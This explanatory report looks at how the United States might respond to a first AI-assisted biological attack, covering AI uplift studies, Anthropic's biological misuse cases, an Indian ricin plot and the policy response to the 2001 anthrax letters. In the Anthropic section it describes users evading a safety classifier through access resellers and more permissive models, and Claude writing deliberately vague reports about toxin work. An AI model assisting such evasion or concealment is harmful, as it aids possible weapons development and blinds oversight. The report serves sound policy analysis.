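# How the United States would probably respond to a first AI-assisted biological attack

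## What would count as an AI-assisted biological attack, and has one happened?

An AI-assisted biological attack is a deliberate release of a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) or a toxin (a poison that a living thing makes) in which an AI system gave the attacker real help. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that one has happened. Police in India have broken up a plot to poison people with ricin, and one account connects the plot to ChatGPT. The AI company Anthropic has also described scientists who used its models for research that could serve a weapons programme. Neither case involved a release. After a first attack, the US government will be under pressure to act quickly. Its choices will depend on what AI did for the attacker and on what officials and the public believe it did.

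"AI" here means two kinds of software. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions and solve problems in ordinary language. Biological design tools do narrower scientific jobs, such as predicting the shape of a protein or proposing a new one, and a layperson can do little with them. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, describes how its reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, got lost in the output of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure tool. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that within a few years AI agents would run the specialist tools for users and explain the results.

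Where a model runs matters too. A hosted model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on the servers of its developer or another provider. Users reach it over the internet, and the company can keep records, watch for signs of danger and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines, and nobody can recall it.

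Specialists call an AI-assisted biological attack misuse, meaning that people use an AI system for harmful ends. Misalignment is a different failure, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend, possibly without a malicious user. A chatbot may help a terrorist simply by following the terrorist's instructions.

### How much help is real help?

An AI system could be involved in a biological attack in three ways. The first is incidental lookup, in which the attacker asks a chatbot something that a search engine would have answered about as well. The transcript would turn up in the case file, but the attack would have gone the same way without the chatbot. The second is decisive help, without which the attacker would have failed, for instance because the model made up for training that the person lacked. In the third, an AI system contributes to the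 design of something new, whether an altered version of a known pathogen or a toxin that nobody had made before. On a strict reading, incidental lookup does not make an attack AI-assisted, but newspapers and legislators may still call it that.

Researchers call the quantity at stake uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and they express it as a ratio:

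U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A value of 1 means the model added nothing, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If a person could not do the task unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio goes to infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for the closest scrutiny, because the model has made a previously harmless person capable of the task. Incidental lookup has a value near 1, while decisive help has one that is infinite or close to it.

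New designs are harder to place on this scale because the fair comparison is with a team of experts who have plenty of time. Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks and let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. Kaelber also argues that the tools cannot invent a virus from nothing and that their users still need laboratory supplies. The success rate has changed the most. For proteins that must bind to a chosen target, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025, so a small team can now attempt what once took a large one.

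### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is the fullest public record of possible biological misuse. It describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. All of these users hid their locations because Anthropic does not offer its service in their countries.

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety classifier, software that screens requests for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute. Anthropic found that the request came through a platform that gave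 dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. It closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then began sending biology questions to other, more permissive models. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the write-ups.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. These viruses kill roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The classifiers limited the researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from the company's weakest class of models, and Anthropic judged the models' help mostly clerical. The plan was at an early stage, though the data suggested that the group probably had virus samples.

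Claude gave far more help in a case involving orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. A customer of an access reseller had Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft a complete grant application in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan, for work at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory. The classifier did not block the request because the proposal dealt with weakening a virus, but the same knowledge would be useful to someone trying to strengthen one.

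The last two researchers worked on toxins. One built an atlas of venom molecules, along with software to optimise them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins they were. The classifier hardly intervened in this work because Anthropic built it to keep known weapons of catastrophic potential away from novices, and these were specialists working on new compounds.

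Anthropic does not claim that any of these working scientists meant harm. Research of this sort can lead to a vaccine as readily as to a weapon. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Even the scientists may not know whether their work is intended for a weapon. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons programme, believed that their work was basic or defensive. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, which protects people who may be innocent but also prevents outsiders from checking its judgement.

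The users in these cases had institutional backing and grants, and several had state support, unlike the lone amateur described in most public warnings. When Anthropic reviewed thirty days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company does not present the cases as evidence that an attack is imminent.

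### The ricin plot in India

On 7 November 2025, the Anti-Terrorism Squad of the Indian state of Gujarat stopped a doctor from Hyderabad at a toll plaza and found pistols and castor oil in his car. He had started but not finished making ricin, a toxin from castor seeds, according to ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, and the police could not say how he intended to use it. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged him and two other men with conspiring, under handlers linked to Islamic State, to poison people in public places. The case was still before the courts in September, when IBTimes UK's *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning* (2026) appeared.

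The evidence that AI was involved is weak. It comes from Indago Technologies' *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), a digest of press reports. Indago sells software for drafting such digests, and the software produced this one in twenty minutes, with staff changing only the formatting. According to the digest, the doctor followed detailed instructions from his handler and used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and sources. Indago cites four news stories for this passage. One of them, The Federal's *Hyderabad doctor's ricin terror plot*, reports that the handler sent the instructions over Telegram and does not mention AI.

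The state broadcaster's account of the charges, News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026), doesn't mention AI either, though it is short and could have left it out. But the NIA does allege AI use when it thinks it has a case. Eight days after that broadcast, it filed charges over the car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort. *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites officials as saying that one of the accused had misused an AI platform. The weapons in that case were explosives. So on present evidence, the ricin case is a foiled plot with a human instructor, and even if the ChatGPT claim is true, it describes incidental lookup.

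Ricin plots also date back decades. The research network GNET cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

Chatbots now turn up more often in the planning of violence of every kind. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. If that continues, investigators of the next biological attack will quite likely find that the attacker had used a chatbot, whether or not it made any difference.

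### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

The most direct evidence is a trial that the nonprofit Active Site published in early 2026. In the trial, 153 novices worked on five biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use a leading language model from mid-2025, and the others had the internet without AI. Transformer reports that only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and that the model gave no significant advantage. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

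Sceptics can fairly take this as support for their view that the obstacles are hands-on skill, materials and motive, none of which better explanations remove. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, too few to show whether missing knowledge is what holds people back. Some biologists go further and dismiss the danger. Kaelber names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy among them, both with experience in AI and synthetic virus design, and regards their attitude as complacent.

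Only 5% to 7% of the trial's 153 participants succeeded, or eight to eleven people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating a finding of "no significant difference" as evidence that a model is safe. They argue that a study should first show that the model's effect lies within bounds fixed in advance. They also criticize AI companies' own uplift studies for small samples and missing control groups. The models in the trial are now about eighteen months old, which is a long time in this field.

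Tests of the models alone are more worrying. In spring 2025 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, introduced a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, and OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. The two results are compatible because a model that can diagnose a failed experiment may still be of little help to a beginner who cannot describe the problem or carry out the remedy. Transformer reports that in exercises Google and Anthropic ran on later models, AI generally sped up the work of experts and confused novices.

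This means the nearer danger comes from people who already have some training. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed agreed, and were more worried about a disgruntled postdoctoral virologist than about an untrained fanatic. Anthropic believes its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

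### How AI's part would come to light

After an attack, investigators would look for evidence of AI use in the AI company's records and on the attacker's devices. A company that runs a hosted model may have the attacker's conversations, and its staff may have noticed the account beforehand, as Anthropic's did in the cases above. In Gujarat, data on the doctor's phone led the police to the two other men. Either source may be unavailable. An open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any company, and some business customers of hosted models have agreements under which the provider keeps no transcripts. Users who go through resellers appear to the developer under a false name. Investigators may never find the attacker, or may not realise that there was one, since a deliberate release of a virus such as chikungunya would, as Anthropic points out, be hard to tell from a natural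 outbreak. Whether the AI mattered would be hardest to establish, because even a full transcript could not prove that the attacker would have failed without it. The public might therefore hear within days that the attacker had used a chatbot, but not learn for years, or ever, whether it had made a difference.

Analysts usually use the anthrax letters, which killed five people in the autumn of 2001, as a guide to what the US government would do in the meantime. They choose this case because it is the deadliest biological attack in modern American history and the government's response to it is the best documented.

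## What did the United States spend after the anthrax letters, and what did it get?

The first anthrax letters were postmarked 18 September 2001, one week after the September 11 attacks, and went to news organisations. Investigators recovered the ones sent to NBC News and the New York Post, and inferred three more from infections at ABC, CBS and a tabloid publisher in Florida. Two more letters, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Patrick Leahy and Tom Daschle, then the majority leader, and contained a finer, more dangerous powder. An aide opened the Daschle letter on 15 October. Twenty-eight people in the surrounding offices tested positive for exposure, and the government's mail service shut down immediately.

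Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The first to die was Robert Stevens, who worked for the Florida publisher, and two more were postal workers in Washington. The other two, a woman in New York and a 94-year-old in Connecticut, caught the disease from a source nobody has traced, so people with no connection to politics or the media had reason to fear their own mail. The notes in the envelopes read "Death to America", and for weeks officials and reporters looked for a link to al-Qaeda or Iraq. The government named an American biodefense scientist as the culprit only in 2008, when all the programmes described below already existed.

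The anthrax letters followed September 11 so closely that nobody can say how much of the later spending they alone caused. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the government's main funder of infectious disease research, attributes its new funding to both events. An attack of the same size in a calmer year might well have led to less spending.

### How the money grew

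President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation on 10 January 2002, three months after the second mailing. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, $1.1 billion of it went to preparedness, disease surveillance and extra hospital capacity. Much of this money could move quickly because the government already had a grant programme for state and local health departments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the programme dated from 1999 and the government greatly expanded it after the attacks.

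The size of the increase depends on which spending is counted. The broadest year-by-year series, in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), covers eleven departments and agencies and includes protection for troops. Subtracting the Defense Department's funding gives a rough civilian figure. The narrowest series, in NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), covers only NIAID's biodefense research. The federal fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2001 ended just before doctors diagnosed the first anthrax case.

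| Fiscal year | All federal spending on biological weapons defence ($ million) | The same without the Defense Department ($ million) | NIAID biodefense research ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | – | – | 33 |
| 2001 | 1,327 | 593 | 42 |
| 2002 | 4,970 | 3,924 | 187 |
| 2003 | 5,604 | 4,551 | 1,162 |
| 2004 | 7,206 | 5,960 | 1,600 |
| 2005 | 9,509 | 8,174 | 1,658 |
| 2006 | 6,722 | 5,043 | 1,664 (estimate) |

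Two items distort the table. The 2001 figures include $175 million for the Postal Service, and without it the civilian baseline is closer to $420 million. The 2005 peak is largely an accounting effect, because it includes about $2.5 billion for Project BioShield that the government was to spend over several years. Even so, civilian spending rose more than tenfold and then stayed high. Spending by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) alone rose from $324 million to nearly $3 billion in one year.

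Research money took a year longer to arrive. NIAID's biodefense budget only quadrupled in 2002, then grew sixfold in 2003, and by 2004 it was 38 times its level before the letters. The White House (2004) put the growth at 30 times, but it counted all of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIAID's parent body, which started from a slightly higher base of $53 million.

Most of the money counted as "biodefense" also served other purposes. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $78.8 billion for civilian programmes over fourteen years, including the budget proposed for 2014 but leaving out anything meant only for soldiers or only for pandemic flu. Less than a fifth of that, $13.9 billion, went to programmes whose only purpose was defence against deliberate biological attack. The rest paid for work that would also be useful in a natural epidemic,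 such as hospital capacity and basic research on infection. This broader spending could be seen as padding, or as the more sensible part of the effort, because epidemics, unlike attacks, are certain to happen.

The research money quickly produced buildings and institutions. NIAID reported in *Emerging Infectious Diseases* that it funded at least 60 major initiatives between 2002 and 2004, including eight regional research centres, two national high-containment laboratories and nine regional ones. Scientists sequenced the genomes of all the agents considered most threatening. Very little money went to stopping people from getting biological weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts combined spending on export controls, work with former Soviet weapons scientists and the policing of dangerous pathogens at $874 million from 2001 to 2008, under 2% of the total.

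### Project BioShield

A drug company had no commercial reason to develop a new anthrax vaccine. Hardly anyone catches anthrax naturally, so the only likely customer was a government that might lose interest before the product was ready. A new vaccine can take fifteen years and cost between $500 million and $1.2 billion. Industry representatives made this argument to Congress after the attacks, according to *Project BioShield* (Gottron, 2011), a history written for Congress.

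In his State of the Union address in January 2003, Bush proposed that the government promise in advance to buy medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and tests against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. The Senate passed the Project BioShield Act by 99 votes to 0 on 19 May 2004, and the House by 414 to 2 on 14 July. Despite this support, it became law only when Bush signed it on 21 July, two years and ten months after the first letters.

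Congress provided the money before it passed the law. A homeland security spending act for fiscal 2004 put $5.593 billion into a special reserve fund, available in stages until 2013. Congress funds most programmes one year at a time, but here it appropriated ten years of money at once to convince companies and their investors that a later Congress would not leave them with a finished vaccine and no buyer.

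The first step in a purchase was for the Department of Homeland Security to assess what a given agent could do to the population. If the danger was great enough to affect national security, the department issued a material threat determination, which was required before anyone could spend money from the fund. By the spring of 2005, it had issued determinations for anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin and radiological or nuclear material. These determinations did not require anyone to spend the money, and they did not rank the threats.

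HHS then decided whether the country needed a countermeasure and which product would serve. The two departments made a joint recommendation, which needed the president's approval, and Bush delegated that task to his budget director. HHS could then sign a contract for a product as much as eight years from a licence. The contract set a fixed price, but under the original law the company was paid only after it had delivered a substantial part of the order to the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's emergency store of medicines, and it got nothing if the product failed in testing.

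Under this arrangement, the company no longer had to worry about finding a buyer for a successful vaccine, but it still bore the whole cost if the vaccine failed. Large drug companies could afford that risk but had better uses for their laboratories. Small ones needed investors who would pay for years of work before any revenue came in.

One of the act's two other main parts loosened the rules for contracts and research grants, with modest results. HHS used a faster form of scientific review for 61 awards through 2009. In the early years these awards took three to nine months instead of the usual nine to eighteen, but the four grants awarded this way in 2009 took eighteen to twenty months.

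The other part, which has mattered far more, allowed the health secretary to authorise unapproved medical products in an emergency. The threat must be serious or life-threatening, the product must reasonably be believed effective, its benefits must outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. HHS first used this power for an anthrax vaccine for military personnel, and then in the 2009 flu pandemic for antiviral drugs, masks and diagnostic tests. Although the law was about terrorism, one of its most useful applications was against a natural disease, when HHS used the same power to authorise the first Covid-19 vaccines.

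### The VaxGen contract

BioShield's first and largest contract failed. The United States already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, but a full course took six doses over eighteen months and then a booster every year. In 2002 NIAID sought a modern replacement that would need no more than three doses. Because development often fails, it paid two companies to develop candidates, Avecia in Britain and VaxGen, a small biotechnology firm in the United States. It reimbursed their costs as they went.

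On 4 November 2004, with that work far from finished, HHS gave VaxGen a BioShield contract worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses, the first 25 million due within two years. The best account of what happened next is *Project Bioshield* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office. VaxGen was at least a year from completing the trials that would settle the dose, and was still working on whether the vaccine would remain stable in storage, as a stockpile requires. NIAID officials told the auditors that they had thought it too early to buy.

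HHS officials put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, based on their own impressions. A senior VaxGen official told GAO that the company had estimated 10% to 15%. Both sides gave these figures after the contract had failed, when VaxGen had an incentive to describe the task as hopeless. But the independent experts GAO consulted also thought the timetable was nearly impossible for any company to meet. HHS officials said they had gone ahead, three years after the letters, because they felt an urgent need to show the public that a better vaccine was coming.

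VaxGen took the contract anyway, counting on HHS to relax the deadlines later. It never had more than 120 employees, and many of the key ones left. The contract also gave it no money for unexpected development work. NIAID then cancelled parts of its own development contract to pay for earlier steps that were running late, which left VaxGen even less able to finish the product.

The requirements also changed. In June 2005, seven months into the contract, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on the evidence it would want before an emergency release. NIAID had assumed that a stockpiled vaccine could be about 30% of the way to a licence, but under the new guidance it would have to be 85% to 90%. HHS had meanwhile begun buying BioThrax as a stopgap, and in January 2006 the FDA told VaxGen that its vaccine would be used only after the BioThrax had run out. Neither decision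 was unreasonable by itself, since an emergency vaccine might go to millions of healthy people. The mistake was signing a nearly billion-dollar contract before the agencies had agreed on what they were buying.

In May 2006 HHS extended the deadlines by two years. On 3 November the FDA halted the next trial because VaxGen had not shown that its vaccine was stable enough, and on 19 December HHS terminated the contract. Payment on delivery kept taxpayers' losses small, as intended. VaxGen kept about $1.5 million for security improvements, and the remaining $877 million or so went back into the fund. But five years after the letters the country still had no new anthrax vaccine, and other companies had learned that a BioShield contract could ruin them.

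### BARDA, and what BioShield bought

Congress changed the system in the same month by passing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. It had been preparing the act since before the termination, in response to wider complaints that BioShield was attracting too few good products. Many promising discoveries never got from the laboratory to the final stages of testing, a gap the industry calls the "valley of death". BioShield's promise to buy a finished product did not help a company that ran out of money during development.

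The act created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, or BARDA, inside HHS. BARDA could pay directly for advanced development, including clinical trials, and it took over managing BioShield contracts. The act also allowed HHS to pay up to half of a BioShield contract in instalments as a company reached agreed milestones. Critics objected that the government would now pay for failures, since most experimental medicines fail, and that officials are worse than companies at choosing products. They were right about the failures, but Congress had already tried leaving that risk with companies, and the VaxGen contract showed that this approach could fail badly too.

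By March 2011 HHS had committed $2.12 billion of BioShield money, not counting the cancelled contract, and more than half of it was for anthrax. The largest share, $691 million, bought 28.75 million doses of BioThrax, the anthrax vaccine the programme had set out to replace. Other contracts covered two anthrax treatments ($470 million together), 20 million doses of a newer smallpox vaccine ($505 million) and a botulism antitoxin ($414 million). About $40 million went on drugs for radiation exposure.

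*The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, a study of how governments came to rely on stockpiled medicines, counts eleven new products in the national stockpile and a further eighty in development, but says BioShield's success is still debated. That success is hard to judge largely because nobody has needed the anthrax and smallpox products in an attack. GAO also found that stockpiled vaccine worth $12 million had expired by 2007 and that losses could exceed $100 million a year from 2008. The armed forces used large amounts of the same vaccine and could have taken the older doses first, but the two departments discussed this in 2004 and did not agree on it.

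HHS also committed the money slowly. Congress had expected it to commit about $560 million a year, but it averaged about $300 million. There were too few products worth buying, and a larger fund could not have fixed that.

### Air samplers and smallpox vaccinations

Two other programmes began within eighteen months of the letters, both meant to protect people against a much larger attack. BioWatch, which started in 2003, put air samplers in major cities to detect a release early enough to hand out antibiotics. Anthrax victims have the best chance if treatment begins before symptoms appear. The samplers drew air through filters that technicians took to a laboratory, so a warning could come a day or more after the release.

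BioWatch has never detected an attack. It has reported genetic traces of dangerous microbes many times, but these came from organisms that live naturally in the environment. The Department of Homeland Security planned a third generation of samplers that would analyse the air on the spot, but cancelled it in 2014. BioWatch cost between $78 million and $115 million a year from 2007 to 2014, or $747 million in total, according to Sell and Watson.

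Whether the money was wasted depends on how likely a large outdoor release is. The review article *Biosurveillance* reports that most experts think the cost is justified if the probability of an attack remains high. But it puts the running cost at only about $14 million a year, and the case is much weaker at seven times that price.

The smallpox vaccination campaign had a clearer target but fell far short of it. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, but officials feared that terrorists or Iraq might have kept the virus. In December 2002, with war against Iraq approaching, Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million health workers who would volunteer to treat the first victims. Up to ten million other emergency workers were to follow. Civilian vaccinations began in January 2003. When the campaign petered out later that year, about 40,000 people had been vaccinated, roughly 8% of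 the first target.

The smallpox vaccine was old and had known, occasionally fatal side effects, and in the spring of 2003 doctors began to report heart inflammation among people who had received it. Congress created a compensation scheme for the injured only after the campaign had begun. Health workers had to weigh a small but definite risk from the vaccine against a disease that no one had caught for a quarter of a century, and most declined it. The administration seems not to have considered the civilian campaign a success, since HHS later left it off a published list of biodefense achievements, as CIDRAP's *Bush administration catalogs biodefense gains, promises more* noted.

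Both programmes show the limits of what money can do after an attack. The government bought samplers and put them on roofs without asking permission, but it could not persuade half a million people to accept a personal risk based on intelligence they were not allowed to see.

### The scientists' complaint

Some microbiologists disliked the new money from the start. "I have been really very upset by the focus on bioterrorism," Stanley Falkow of Stanford University told Miller in *Bioterrorism Research*. On 4 March 2005, *Science* published an open letter to the NIH director, organised by Richard Ebright of Rutgers University and signed by more than 750 researchers. They argued that biodefense was drawing money and people away from diseases that actually killed Americans.

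The letter compared NIAID grants from 1996 to 2000 with those from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned the most feared weapons agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants for the harmless microbes that biologists use as models fell from 490 to 289, and grants for disease-causing microbes outside the biodefense list fell from 627 to 457. The signatories called this "a crisis for NIH-supported microbiological research".

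NIAID replied within two weeks and made some strong points. It said that the second period in the letter was eight months shorter than the first, and that the letter covered grants from four review panels, whereas by 2004 thirty panels were handling applications on how bacteria work. It also said that its budget outside biodefense had risen by more than half between 2000 and 2005, and that biodefense money was also paying for work on tuberculosis, influenza and food poisoning. According to NIAID, the $1.5 billion had never been available for ordinary microbiology, because the administration would otherwise have given it to the Defense Department or Homeland Security.

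The evidence therefore does not support the charge that biodefense took money from the rest of the budget, but NIAID's own tables give the signatories some support. Its non-biodefense project grants peaked at 3,478 in 2003 and fell to an estimated 3,280 by 2005, while biodefense grants rose from 491 to 887. NIAID attributed the drop to rising costs per grant at a time when its budget was levelling off. Funding for non-biodefense work still grew by about 4% a year in 2004 and 2005, but it paid for fewer projects. Researchers move toward work that attracts grants, so such a shift can change a field even if funding for existing work is not cut.

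### After the fear had faded

Biodefense spending remained high after the anthrax letters left the news. In Sell and Watson's series, civilian funding was between $5.5 billion and $5.9 billion in every year from 2006 to 2013 except 2009, when a second block of BioShield money raised it to $8.2 billion. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, credit the sustained funding to support from both parties under Bush and Barack Obama. By then, laboratories, companies and agency offices depended on the money, and a run of natural outbreaks gave them new reasons to ask for it.

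Programmes without such defenders did worse. Many of the roughly 2,000 state and local public health laboratories bought equipment and hired staff after 2001, but *Giants on Clay Feet* describes that surge as brief. The proposed 2014 budget would have given state and local preparedness $658 million, 30% less than in 2002, and cut the hospital programme to 46% below its 2006 level. These grants paid for the people who would have to recognise an outbreak and treat the sick, and they were easier to cut than a contract or a half-built laboratory.

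The ten-year BioShield fund was less secure than its designers had promised. By early 2011 Congress had taken out $1.18 billion, more than a fifth of the fund. Most of that, $710 million, went to BARDA to develop countermeasures, which served the same purpose. Another $304 million went to NIAID research and $137 million to pandemic flu. In defence of these transfers, Gottron mentions that HHS was not managing to spend the money anyway. Companies complained that investors would stop trusting a guarantee that Congress could revise every year.

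In 2013 Congress renewed BioShield for five years and authorized $2.8 billion, but this time it did not provide the money in advance, so officials have had to request it each year. Former senator Tom Daschle warned in 2018 that this left companies too uncertain to invest, the problem BioShield had been created to solve.

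## How did the anthrax letters change the rules on handling dangerous pathogens?

Congress tightened the law on dangerous pathogens much faster than it set up Project BioShield. President Bush signed one statute on 26 October 2001, eleven days after an aide opened the Daschle letter, and another on 12 June 2002. Both concerned select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the federal government lists because they could do the most harm. Congress had ordered the list in 1996, after a man in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail.

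### Plague by mail order

The buyer was Larry Wayne Harris, who had training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations. In May 1995 he ordered three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which sold microbes only to established laboratories, so he sent false information on a fake letterhead and gave his home address. When he phoned to complain about the delay, what he said about his planned experiments made the staff suspicious. They told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and the warning reached the local police through Ohio's health departments. Officers found the unopened vials in the glove compartment of his car.

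It was unclear what crime Harris had committed. He was first charged with receiving stolen property, which carried at most 18 months in jail, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) explains that no law stopped him or anyone else from acquiring plague. Federal rules restricted access to dangerous diseases of livestock and crops, but there were no equivalent rules for human diseases.

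Morse, a CDC scientist, co-chaired the government committee that set out to close this loophole. The CDC presented the committee's plan to a Senate hearing on 6 March 1996, and Congress enacted it seven weeks later as section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. The health secretary had to draw up a list of agents, considering how badly each harms people, how easily it spreads and whether vaccines or treatments exist. The first list had 42 entries.

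The resulting rule took effect on 15 April 1997 and covered only transfers. A laboratory that shipped or received a listed agent had to register with the CDC, train its staff, have proper facilities and guard against unlawful access. A laboratory that already had anthrax in its freezer did not have to tell anyone unless it sent some elsewhere. The focus on transfers fitted the Harris case, in which the danger had come from a sale. Congress had also insisted that the agents remain available for research and teaching. The American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members to comment on the draft.

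The weakness of this approach became clear in the autumn of 2001, when the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had anthrax bacteria, particularly the Ames strain used in the letters. The CDC's list was probably incomplete, because it included only laboratories that had sent or received the bacteria since April 1997. FBI investigators made their own list from transfer and inventory records, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). They started with 16 American laboratories that might have the strain and eventually confirmed that 15 did. The transfer rule had given them useful records, but the government still had no register of who possessed anthrax bacteria.

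### Two statutes in eight months

Section 817 of the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 created two crimes involving biological agents and toxins. The first was possessing an agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by research, protection or another peaceful purpose, and it carried up to ten years in prison. The law exempted microbes in their natural setting, so a landowner with a plague-infected rodent on the property would not be breaking it. Under this provision, prosecutors could probably have charged Harris with possessing the plague itself.

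The second crime applied to "restricted persons", who could no longer possess, ship or receive a select agent for any reason. They included fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally and anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. People who had been dishonourably discharged from the armed forces or committed to a mental institution were also restricted. So were citizens of countries that the State Department considered sponsors of terrorism, unless they were permanent residents.

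Neither provision gave the government a way to know who had the agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 was meant to do that by requiring anyone who wanted to possess, use or transfer a select agent to register and show a lawful purpose. The health secretary had to keep a national database of registered holders' names and locations, what they held and, where the holder knew it, information that would help to identify each sample and its source. The FBI had lacked this information. Congress also made it a crime for anyone to possess a select agent without registering, according to a later report by the U.S. House of Representatives.

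Anyone who handled the agents needed a legitimate reason and a background check. The laboratory sent names and identifying details to the health secretary and the attorney general, and the attorney general searched criminal, immigration and national security databases. The health department then granted or denied access, and the laboratory had to resubmit the names at least every five years. Today, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the applicant submits a form and two fingerprint cards, and a dedicated FBI group reviews them. Applicants who are turned down can ask for a review, but the government may rely on evidence it keeps secret from them.

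| | Before April 1997 | April 1997 to February 2003 | After February 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a listed agent | No registration | No registration, though from October 2001 possession was a crime for restricted persons or without a peaceful purpose | Registration, with criminal penalties for unregistered possession |
| Sending or receiving one | No registration or reporting | Registration with the CDC | Registration, with government approval and tracking of shipments |
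| Staff | No federal requirements | Training | Training, a legitimate need for access and an FBI check |
| Security | No federal requirements | Safeguards against unlawful access | A security plan, prompt reports of theft or loss, and government inspections |

The 2002 act also created a parallel list at the Department of Agriculture for agents that cause disease in animals and plants. Officials chose many of them for the harm they could do to farming and trade.

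The detailed rules came out in December 2002. *Sweeping controls on select agents* (Brickley) reported official estimates that the rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. By the end of 2012, just over 400 facilities were registered and about 13,000 people were approved for access. The estimate of 1,500 institutions may have been too high, but some laboratories had certainly decided that keeping their samples was not worth the trouble.

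### Lost collections

Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection before either statute existed. On 9 October 2001 news reports linked the first anthrax death to a strain from Ames, Iowa, where the university is based. Its collection held more than 100 tubes, some dating from 1928. Officials told the dean of veterinary medicine that he would need guards around the clock, at $30,000 a month. On 11 October he and two colleagues asked the FBI, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture whether they should destroy the collection, and all three said yes. Staff sterilised it that evening and burned the vials the next day. The Ames strain had actually come from Texas and got its name from the address on a shipping container, according to the Iowa State Daily's *Ames anthrax famous, but strain from other state* (2002).

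The dean said that a national repository already had the genetic material, so little may have been lost in that case. KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011) describes Anne Vidaver, a plant pathologist in Nebraska, who was studying a bacterium that makes grass poisonous to sheep when the government added it to the list. Vidaver could not get the money for the new security measures, so she destroyed the cultures. A government laboratory had duplicates, but Vidaver knew of colleagues who had destroyed unique samples. A survey by the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall documented 13 such episodes, though Imperiale acknowledged that it could not measure how common the practice was.

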